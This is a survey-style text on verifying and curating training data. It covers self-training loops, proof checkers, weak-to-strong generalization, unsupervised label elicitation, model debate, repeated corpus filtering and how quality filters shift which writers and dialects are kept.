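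In one self-training loop, the model writes a task in one sentence, along with a program that carries it out, and the program's output becomes the answer key. The model then attempts the task eight times, seeing only the sentence and the input. It is then trained on the attempts that match the key, but only for tasks where one to seven of the eight attempts match. The aim is to train on tasks that the model can solve but hasn't mastered.

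The model's programs contained the same misreading as its answers. On all 431 tasks that the researchers could check in the first round of one run, the answer key had the wrong count. After three rounds, the model gave the right answer in at most 3 per cent of attempts on test items where the misreading mattered. When the original, unaltered model wrote the program for the key, the figure rose to between 23 and 58 per cent in four runs, and one run reached 88 per cent after six rounds. The researchers knew that the original model didn't have this misreading, but a developer looking for unknown errors wouldn't know which model to trust.

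Running code did correct mistakes about Python itself. The base model usually rounded 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number and returns 54. The model made this mistake in 61 per cent of attempts before training, and a mistake about division in 41 per cent. After training, both rates fell to between 4 and 19 per cent.

A correct key isn't always enough to remove a misreading. Chauhan and colleagues also trained the model to count positions from zero when a task asked for "the k-th smallest" number. The model did so in at least 99 per cent of attempts, so almost none matched the correct key and the loop had hardly anything to train on. The misreading barely changed in one six-round run, but in another the loop corrected it after a slow start.

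Corrections also introduced new errors. After the model learned to include the limit itself, it increasingly included the next number above a limit that wasn't in the list. For example, when asked how many of 3, 5, 7 and 9 are at most 6, it might count the 7. By the third round, it overcounted in 18 to 38 per cent of attempts on such lists, which the old misreading had handled correctly. The altered model had written only 4 tasks of this type out of 10,924, so the loop offered little to correct the new error. When the researchers explicitly asked for such tasks, none of the 2,061 they could check was of this type. A developer who tested only the cases that the old misreading got wrong would have seen steady improvement.

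### A correct proof can still be hard to judge

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee in the table, even for arguments that nobody yet understands, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A result about matrix multiplication shows what that guarantee leaves out. The best possible methods for multiplying two n-by-n matrices need about n^ω operations, while the schoolbook method needs about n³. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known method had an exponent of about 2.371. Many researchers expected ω to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page proof, written by an internal model, that ω is exactly 9/4.

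Lean has verified OpenAI's claim that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the formal statement covers programs that add, subtract and multiply. The theorem in OpenAI's paper also allows division and gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications and divisions for each matrix size, but the formal check covers neither. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, reports an independent rebuild of all 592 modules of the Lean proof, which two separate checking programs then accepted.

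But Lean would also accept a proof that ω is at most 3, which follows directly from the schoolbook method. A person has to know the history of the problem to see that one theorem is trivial and the other is remarkable. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was less surprised by the value than by the existence of a proof. Aaronson had expected proving any exponent above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

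The people who release a proof can miss its importance too. OpenAI's paper also contains a lower bound on the size of circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the first bound for such problems to grow faster than the length of the list, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

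Making the work clear took further effort. OpenAI published the faster multiplication method in October, and several researchers soon found their own proofs that it works. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other specialists. A developer who trains on everything that Lean accepts would give trivial and remarkable theorems the same weight and have no reason to prefer a clear proof to an obscure one. Measuring how the data affects a trained model could help with both problems.

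### Convergence to the verifier's belief

Most verifiers are less reliable than Lean, and the effect of their mistakes changes over repeated rounds of retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies a verifier that accepts any answer close enough to its own estimate of the right one. The model generates answers scattered around its own estimate, and the accepted ones are, on average, closer to the verifier's estimate, so retraining moves the model toward the verifier's estimate.

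Suppose the truth is 10, the verifier's belief is 9, and each round halves the distance between the model and 9. (The actual rate depends on how strict the verifier is.)

| Model's starting estimate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 8.63 | 9 |
| 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 9.75 | 9.38 | 9 |

The error falls from 4 to 1 for the model that starts at 6, but rises from 0.2 to 1 for the one that starts at 9.8. For the model that starts at 12, the error falls to 0.25 after two rounds and then rises to 1, so a developer who stopped measuring after the second round would think the loop was working well.

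Filtering can help even a model that is right on average, because it reduces the random variation in the model's estimate. Suppose that training on different samples of real data would give estimates scattered around 10 with variance V. One round halves each estimate's distance from 9, which reduces the variance to V/4 but moves the average to 9.5. The expected squared error then changes from V to

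V/4 + 0.25,

which is an improvement if V is greater than 1/3. After many rounds the squared error approaches 1, which is an improvement only if V was greater than 1. If V is 0.5, the error falls to 0.375 after one round and rises to 0.59 after two, so the developer should stop after the first.

The paper proves the general version for linear regression. If the number of accepted examples grows from round to round without limit, the model converges to the verifier's belief from any starting point. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. Even with a verifier whose belief is exactly right, training takes many rounds, because each round removes only part of the model's error.

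In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the model converged to the verifier's belief instead of the truth. The researchers also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own images. Their verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and they kept the 10 per cent of images of each digit that it rated most realistic. The quota for each digit prevented easy digits from dominating the selection.

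They scored the results by FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on those images itself. Through the verifier, the generator in effect received information from images it had never seen. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed, and without any verifier, quality declined severely.

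A third experiment retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries. The model's scores rose and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting level, so unfiltered retraining doesn't always lead to collapse. This experiment can't show the effect of a biased verifier, because the same human summaries were used both to filter the model's summaries and to score it.

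### When the check is reliable but good answers are scarce

Amin and colleagues reach a much more optimistic conclusion, but they assume a quality function that correctly identifies good answers. In each round of their procedure, the model attempts every question k times, and the quality function selects a correct attempt if there is one. Questions without a correct attempt go to an outside source, such as human annotators, whose answers may be wrong most of the time. The training data includes all of these outside answers, and nobody has to mark the correct ones.

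The loop still converges to a model that answers every question correctly, provided that at least a fraction β of the outside answers to any set of questions is correct. Once a correct answer is in the training data, the next model gives it often enough that it appears among the k attempts, and the quality function then identifies it. The number of unsolved questions therefore falls, and the outside answers are concentrated on those that remain.

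To reach an accuracy of 1 − ε, with the most favourable weighting that the paper suggests, it is enough to run

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2/β + 1

rounds. If only one outside answer in ten is correct (β = 0.1) and the goal is 95 per cent accuracy, that means 58 rounds. With 10,000 questions, the theorem asks for about 174 attempts at each question per round. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, but they show how little the procedure demands of the outside source.

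However, the procedure requires a quality function that recognises good answers without error, which is plausible for arithmetic and for some programs. If the function accepted a wrong answer, that answer would enter the training data as correct and the question would not go to the outside source. The paper leaves uncertain and non-binary judgements of quality to future work.

### Convergence to what curators prefer

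For pictures and many kinds of writing there is no correct answer to converge to, and the filter reflects taste. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four images for each request, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that they choose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this choice with a reward r(x), where a higher reward makes users more likely to choose image x. If users choose among many images and the next model learns the distribution of the chosen ones perfectly, then

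p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) × exp(r(x)),

where p_t(x) is the probability that the model of round t produces x. After t rounds, exp(r(x)) has multiplied the original probability t times.

A mild preference therefore grows with each round. Suppose a model produces equal numbers of sunsets and street scenes, and exp(r) is 20 per cent higher for sunsets. Sunsets make up 55 per cent of its images after one round and more than 97 per cent after 20. If only curated images go into training, the model eventually produces just the kinds of image with the highest reward.

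Ferbach and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever class it chose. Nobody had expressed a preference for any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the proportions of the classes grew steadily more unequal.

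Mixing in real photographs kept the proportions roughly equal while the average reward still rose. The researchers also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the real data. When users choose among four images, the proof applies only if curated images make up less than a quarter of the training set. It also assumes that users' tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let tastes shift towards what the model produces. Whatever starts with an advantage eventually takes over if all the data is curated, but with enough reference data the system settles into the same state from any starting point.

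Real data is a weaker defence against people who select training data maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in experiments with CIFAR-10 that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

### Scoring synthetic data in groups

As with influence scores, judging examples one at a time misses how much they repeat one another, and generated examples tend to be especially alike. To test how much this matters, Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, built groups of synthetic texts that covered from 1 to 20 topics but had nearly the same average effect on a model when their members were scored one by one. They then trained the model on each whole group and measured how its loss changed on a small reference set. These group scores varied far more than the averages of the individual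 scores.

Next, they trained models on groups chosen in three ways and compared average test scores. The pretraining averages below come from eight tests and the post-training ones from six.

| Setting and group size | Random choice | Best individual scores | Best group scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 5,120 texts | 30.86 | 31.20 | 31.99 |
| Pretraining, 10,240 texts | 30.82 | 30.54 | 31.00 |
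| Post-training, 128 texts | 34.21 | 33.53 | 35.22 |
| Post-training, 512 texts | 33.96 | 34.16 | 35.15 |

Group scoring did best in all four comparisons, and individual scoring did worse than random choice in two of them. But the pretraining advantage is fragile, because almost all of the 0.79-point lead over individual scoring in the first row comes from one reading test, SQuAD, where group scoring got 16.19 and individual scoring got 10.25. The post-training results are more consistent.

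Scoring a group takes a lot of computation because each score requires a training run. Jiao and Xiong show that individual scores are most likely to mislead when a group's examples push the model's parameters in very different directions. Measuring this spread takes much less computation. When they used it to choose which fifth of the groups to score fully, they found 75 per cent of the top tenth, compared with 20 per cent when they chose at random.

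### Self-play and training without labels

In some loops, the model also supplies the problems. In Absolute Zero, from 2025, a model proposes programming tasks and solves them, and running the code checks both the tasks and the solutions. In self-play systems such as SPIRAL, a model plays games against itself, and the rules determine the winner. In SPICE, the model writes questions about documents, which provide outside information, and then answers them. INTUITOR uses no outside check and rewards the model's own confidence.

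*R-Diverse* (2026) observes that self-play training may collapse after an initial improvement, and attributes part of this to problems that only look varied. A system may require variety within each batch but repeat the same types of problem in later batches, or it may count two problems as different because they are worded differently, even though they need the same reasoning. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that some systems trained on games also improve at other reasoning tasks, but warns that self-play can produce brittle skills.

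*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a model trained only on its own judgments can match one trained with true answers. The researchers used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The researchers dropped the solutions on which its verdicts were too divided, then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted over those it had rejected.

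| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| Own judgements, one round | 40.7 |
| Own judgements, three rounds | 44.1 |
| Own judgements, easy puzzles before harder ones | 44.8 |
| True answers, one round | 46.6 |
| True answers, easy puzzles before harder ones | 53.3 |

The model's own judgements were therefore useful, but less so than true answers, and the gap depended on the model's size. A 12-billion-parameter model that also used its own criticism to revise its solutions reached 52.8 per cent, almost the same as the 53.6 per cent it reached with true answers. A 1-billion-parameter model improved from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent at best, and most settings made it worse.

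Training on a broader collection of problems, including proofs with no automatic check, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a standard mathematics test only from 75.8 to 77.4. Qi and colleagues suspect that models have difficulty distinguishing sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning in such problems.

They also found that training on the model's own judgements improved its success on a single attempt but hardly changed how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. They conclude that the training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Chauhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that even reinforcement learning with correct answers rarely goes beyond what the base model can produce.

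This is a serious objection to the idea that a model can teach itself new skills, but 32 attempts are not many. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 32 attempts will produce a solution only 3 per cent of the time, so the problem will usually look beyond its ability. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one solution is over 99 per cent. A majority vote would almost certainly discard that solution, but a proof checker would accept it, and training on it could turn a rare success into a common one.

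## Extending human judgement with partial expertise and model assistance

Proof checkers and test suites can check only a small part of what developers would like to train on. No program can confirm a diagnosis or an analysis of a company's accounts, and for the hardest cases no single expert can either. Developers then have to extend the judgement people do have, often with help from models.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

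A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be certain that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this kind of partial knowledge to estimate how often a model is right.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer falls in one expert's field. The method picks one of the K experts at random for each question and asks whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no only rules out one option. The researchers call this second kind of feedback a complementary label.

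Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of the ruled-out options that the model avoided choosing. A correct answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the random choice of expert makes every wrong option equally likely to be the one ruled out. So

q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose each question has four options, experts have ruled out one option on each of 300 questions, and the model avoided that option on 276 of them. Then q = 0.92, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76, although nobody knows the right answer to any of the questions. The estimate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the experts had supplied 300 full answers. Matching that precision by ruling out single options takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, or about 3.6 times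 here.

These labels are less useful for cleaning data than for comparing models trained on different datasets when the target set has no answer key. If the developer discards the 24 answers that experts ruled out, the share of correct answers rises only from 76 to 83 per cent.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers. On a set of medical licensing questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.67 per cent for one model, and the full answer key gave 92.66. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average was also close (77.00 against 77.97), but the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining complementary labels with some ordinary ones reduced this to 1.6. The method worked poorly on sorting Japanese financial reports by industry, a task with 16 options, where complementary labels alone gave 10.75 per cent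 and ordinary labels gave 19.35.

The researchers generated the experts' replies in these tests from the known answers instead of asking real doctors or financial analysts, so every reply was correct. Real experts make mistakes. If the expert whose field contains the right answer wrongly says no one time in ten, the estimate in the example above drops from 76 to 69 per cent. Comparisons between models would mostly still hold, as long as the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes.

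The method also needs a list of options that can be divided cleanly among experts. Yin and colleagues suggest that debugging a large piece of software would qualify, because each engineer can rule out their own component. A new idea in mathematics rarely comes with such a list.

### Choosing what experts look at

A model can also save expert time by finding the cases that most need human judgement. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google does this for adverts that may break its policies. A language model first labels a large collection of adverts, for example as clickbait or harmless. The system then groups similar adverts and looks for pairs that are nearly alike but have different labels. Experts judge only those pairs. The system uses some of their verdicts to train the model and the rest to test it, then repeats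 the cycle.

Policy experts often disagree about adverts, so success is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After training on a few hundred expert labels, a model with 3.25 billion parameters reached a kappa with experts of 0.56 on an easier task and 0.38 on a harder one, compared with 0.36 and 0.23 after training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did no better with expert labels than with crowd labels.

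The choice of adverts explains only part of the gain, since the expert labels were also more accurate and about 40 per cent of them were positive, compared with about 5 per cent of the crowd labels. Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement between experts exceeds a kappa of 0.8. Experts are unlikely to agree that well about material at the edge of their understanding.

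### Strong students of weak teachers

Partial expertise still leaves questions that no available expert can help with. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether a strong model could learn from a supervisor that is often wrong. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model, trained on true answers, labelled new examples, and a much larger model trained on those labels. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

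(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on true answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half of the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded confident predictions. Students recovered much less when the task was to predict which ChatGPT replies people would prefer. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with other models. Of the variations it tried, only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently.

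The student can surpass its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task from pretraining. The labels mainly indicate which task to do, and the student may be unable or slow to copy the teacher's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simplified kind of student, one that learns linearly and can represent only some patterns. They divide the teacher's squared error into a part I that the student can reproduce, and so inherits, and a part F that it filters out. If A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, then

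teacher's error = I + F and student's error = I + A.

A student has a lower error than its teacher when the error it filters out, F, is greater than the error it adds, A. If a teacher's error of 5 is made up of components of 4 and 1, and A is 2, a student that filters out the larger component has an error of 1 + 2 = 3. A student that filters out the smaller one has an error of 4 + 2 = 6, which is higher than the teacher's. So a teacher's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are.

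Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show whether a student will outperform its teacher. They construct two situations in which the questions, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, but the correct labels differ. One teacher's student outperforms that teacher in the first situation and does worse than it in the second. A developer needs some correct labels to tell the two situations apart. The number needed to choose among teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how much their students differ, not on the size of the student model.

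It is less clear how far this applies to material that no person understands. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models were pretrained on human writing about similar tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. They also warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a small model's errors.

### When a filter removes the hard questions

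One way to improve weak labels is to keep only those the teacher is confident in. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tested this on mathematics problems. The teacher answered each problem ten times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave its most common answer. Raising the confidence threshold made the remaining labels more accurate. The student also improved at first, but it got worse once the threshold passed a certain point.

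The stricter filter changed the mix of questions as well as the labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66. Counting and probability, a topic on which the teacher was often uncertain, fell from 10.79 to 4.31 per cent of the data. The student therefore trained mostly on problems its teacher could already solve.

In a second stage, Shi and colleagues recover some of the problems that the filter removed. The student from the first stage answers them, a new confidence filter keeps some of its answers, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on these together with the data kept in the first stage. With Llama 3 models, where an 8-billion-parameter teacher labelled data for a 70-billion-parameter student, accuracy on a test of school mathematics was 75.2 per cent without a filter, 80.3 with one and 81.5 after the second stage. On a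 harder test, the second stage added only 0.8 points, or four more correct answers out of 500. Most of the benefit came from the first filter. The second stage can't recover every problem, because a student that is consistently wrong about a hard one will pass its own confidence filter.

A teacher's internal activity may be a better guide to its reliability than its consistency is. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict from that activity whether an answer was right. They then used the network to filter the teacher's answers to other questions. In the results below, the first two rows are averages over five multiple-choice tests, and the last row is for competition mathematics.

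| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Before training | Random teacher labels | Filtered teacher labels | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

The filter helped the OLMo2 student a lot but the others only a little, because they gained almost as much from unfiltered labels. The mathematics result is striking because the teacher solved fewer than one problem in twenty. But the method still needs true answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Developers could train such a filter on easier mathematics and apply it to harder mathematics, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues did, but they couldn't check it directly on problems without known answers.

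### Labels that a model finds coherent

Some methods do without a teacher and true answers altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model search for a set of labels that fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a labelled set D the score

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

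The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ for an example xᵢ after seeing all the other labelled examples, and α sets how much this counts. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, such as that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right. Without such rules, the search can give every example the same label, because identical labels are very easy to predict.

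The search works as follows:

1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the best-scoring one.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by d, accept it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that declines over the search.
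5. Repeat from step 2, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

With the researchers' settings, the search has an 82 per cent chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 2 if it comes at the first step, and a 21 per cent chance if it comes at the thousandth. The search can therefore undo early mistakes easily, and it becomes more selective about whether later labels fit the rest.

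| Task | Accuracy with existing labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5 | 79.7 |

The existing labels are true answers, except in the Alpaca row, where each came from a single human annotator. The last task is interesting because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged about 60 per cent, much worse than the model's labels. The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

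Later work makes these results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between an unprompted model and one prompted with many true labels. A simple method that reuses the model's predictions as examples and removes contradictions closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the benefit of true labels grew by about 10 points, while the simple methods improved far less or not at all. This is probably because a few thousand labels mostly bring out what a model already knows, whereas many more can teach it something new.

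Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to 46 per cent. On TruthfulQA, the rule for contradictions used the true labels, because it required answers that shared a true label to get the same predicted label. One obviously false answer could therefore determine the labels of several others, so the 90.9 per cent in the table is probably too high.

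ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not infer this preference, and its labels were no better than guesses.

A more worrying failure is when the model finds a coherent concept that isn't the one the developer wanted. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, though not ICM itself, on politicians' statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the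 solutions. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics.

These failures could be hard to notice, because a developer who needs such a method has no true labels to check it with. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this type succeed when the pretrained model already approximates whatever generated the data well. That condition is plausible for helpfulness and school mathematics. It is least plausible for a correct idea that contradicts most of what the model has read, which a search for coherent labels might well mark as false.

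### Debate as a check on expert data

Developers also buy difficult questions and answers from experts, and those contain mistakes too. Scale AI, which sells such data, uses debates between models to find the mistakes. Two models solve the problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, they argue over several rounds, and another model decides whether the expert's answer is correct.

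The company reports that, on a private set of more than 500 very difficult problems, debate caught 82 per cent of wrong answers, while a single model caught 23 per cent. But debate also wrongly flagged a larger share of correct answers, by an average of 29 percentage points across the test sets. Half the answers in those sets were wrong, and false alarms would do more harm in data with fewer wrong answers.

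Suppose 100 of 1,000 expert answers are wrong. Debate would catch 82 of them, but it would also flag at least 261 of the 900 correct ones. Discarding every flagged answer would cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, but it would remove more than three correct answers for every wrong one. If the correct answers it flags are mainly ones the models find hard to follow, discarding them would do the same damage as Shi and colleagues' confidence filter. Sending flagged answers to another expert is safer.

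Scale AI keeps people in the process, and it says that debate cut the share of items flagged in the final human review from 9 to 1 per cent. This is good evidence that the models catch many of the errors people catch, but the review can't reveal errors that both miss. When the company offered experts the debate's feedback as they wrote, 15 per cent engaged with it, and 87 per cent of that group changed a wrong answer to a right one. However, the experts who chose to engage may have been the ones most willing to reconsider.

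The company has a stake in these results, and comparing debate with single models does not show whether the arguing itself helps. Two models that solved the problem independently and flagged any disagreement might do nearly as well. Other work offers some support for debate. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which weak models could judge the correctness of stronger ones by following a debate between two expert models. Epoch AI's AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found serious errors that professional mathematicians had missed, although this is evidence for model assistance in general rather than for debate.

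### Filtering a corpus repeatedly

Models can also apply a written standard to a whole pretraining corpus. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes doing this repeatedly. A developer trains a model on the corpus, then has it score every document against a "constitution", a written statement of what content is acceptable. The next model trains on the documents that pass, then filters them again. Young's aim is to remove harmful content, but the same loop could use any written standard of quality.

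Young proves that the loop eventually stops changing the corpus, because the filter only removes documents and there are finitely many of them. But the same proof would work for a filter that deleted documents at random, and the corpus could end up empty.

The paper also shows that if each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful content, (1 − p)ⁿ of it is left after n rounds. With p = 0.8, three rounds would leave 0.8 per cent. This assumes that every round catches harmful documents that earlier rounds missed. If the filter misses the same 20 per cent each time, 20 per cent is left however many rounds it runs. Young acknowledges that later rounds may find less.

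A further theorem is meant to limit the loss of useful documents. If S is the share of harmful documents removed, U the set of useful documents and B the documents that are both useful and harmful, it states that

share of useful documents kept ≥ 1 − S × |B|/|U|.

The bound can't hold for every filter. If the filter deletes everything, S is 1 and the share kept is zero, but the right-hand side is above zero whenever some useful documents are harmless. The bound holds if the filter never removes a harmless document and removes documents in B at no higher a rate than other harmful ones. Those are assumptions about how good the filter is, which is what a developer would want to find out.

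The paper contains no experiments, so the idea that models trained on cleaner text become better filters remains untested. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that models trained without toxic pages were worse at recognising toxicity, which is a reason to doubt the idea. Young replies that overtly harmful text would look abnormal to a model trained on textbooks and scientific papers. That may be so, but an original argument might also look abnormal, and a filter that treats unfamiliarity as a warning sign would tend to remove it.

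When the loop stops, the final model accepts every document it trained on, which shows only that the model and the corpus are consistent with each other. If a misconception is widespread in the corpus, the model will probably learn it and accept the documents that repeat it, much as self-training converges on a verifier's belief.

Evidence that the corpus is good has to come from outside the loop, and Young proposes that people read a random sample. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 3,000 documents, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that still allows for up to 10 million bad ones. The check also covers only faults that the reviewers can recognise, so it provides little evidence about material beyond their expertise.

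Reviewers would also need to read some of the rejected documents, because a sample of the final corpus can't show what the filter wrongly removed. Young suggests paying particular attention to documents that one model accepts and its successor rejects. If experts have time for only a few hundred documents, these are a sensible place to start, because the two models applied the same written standard differently.

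## Which writers, subjects and styles the filters favour

Reading the texts a filter rejected, as Young suggests, can reveal individual mistakes, but it is less likely to reveal that the filter is shifting the whole collection towards certain writers and subjects, because each decision may look defensible on its own.

### How a quality rule becomes a value choice

Give each document a selection weight w, which is its chance of entering the training set or the number of times training uses it. Let z record a trait, with z = 1 for pages in a particular dialect and z = 0 for all others. The dialect's share of the pool is the average of z, written E[z]. After selection, each page counts in proportion to its weight, so the share becomes E[wz]/E[w]. The change is

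E[wz]/E[w] − E[z] = Cov(w, z)/E[w],

where Cov(w, z) = E[wz] − E[w]E[z] is the covariance, which is positive if pages with the trait tend to have higher weights. Evolutionary biologists use the same identity, part of the Price equation, to describe natural selection. It holds for any rule and any trait. A trait that goes along with being kept becomes more common even if the filter can't detect it and nobody wanted it.

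Suppose a dialect makes up 10 per cent of a pool, and a filter passes 4 per cent of dialect pages and 10.67 per cent of the rest. The average weight, which is the share of all pages that pass, is 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.1067 = 0.10. The covariance between a page's weight and whether it is in the dialect is 0.1 × 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.10 = −0.006. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives the change in the dialect's share, −0.006/0.10 = −0.06. The share therefore falls by six percentage points, from 10 to 4 per cent.

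A small difference in scores is enough to produce these pass rates. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, the average dialect page scores half a standard deviation below the average for other pages. How much damage this gap does depends on how strict the filter is.

| Share of the pool kept | Dialect pages that pass | Other pages that pass | Dialect's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
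| 90% | 80% | 91% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 4% | 10.67% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 1.08% | 2.5% |

Developers also tend to filter text that others have already filtered, as Marin does. If a second filter had the same pass rates as the one that keeps 10 per cent, and its errors were independent, the dialect's share would drop to 1.5 per cent.

### School newspapers and "about me" pages

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether the filter behind GPT-3 favours some writers over others. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, as a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and used each school's address to link its pupils' writing to census data on the area.

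Schools in richer, more urban and better educated places got higher scores. In a regression on 968 schools, the average score (a probability between 0 and 1) was 0.069 lower in a fully rural county than in a fully urban one. It rose by 0.01 with each doubling of local home values, and by 0.059 as the share of adults with degrees went from none to all. Combined, these effects predict a score about 0.11 higher (0.069 + 0.4 × 0.059 + 2 × 0.01) for an urban school where half of the adults have degrees than for a rural one where a tenth do and homes cost a quarter as much. Together, all the factors in the regression explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

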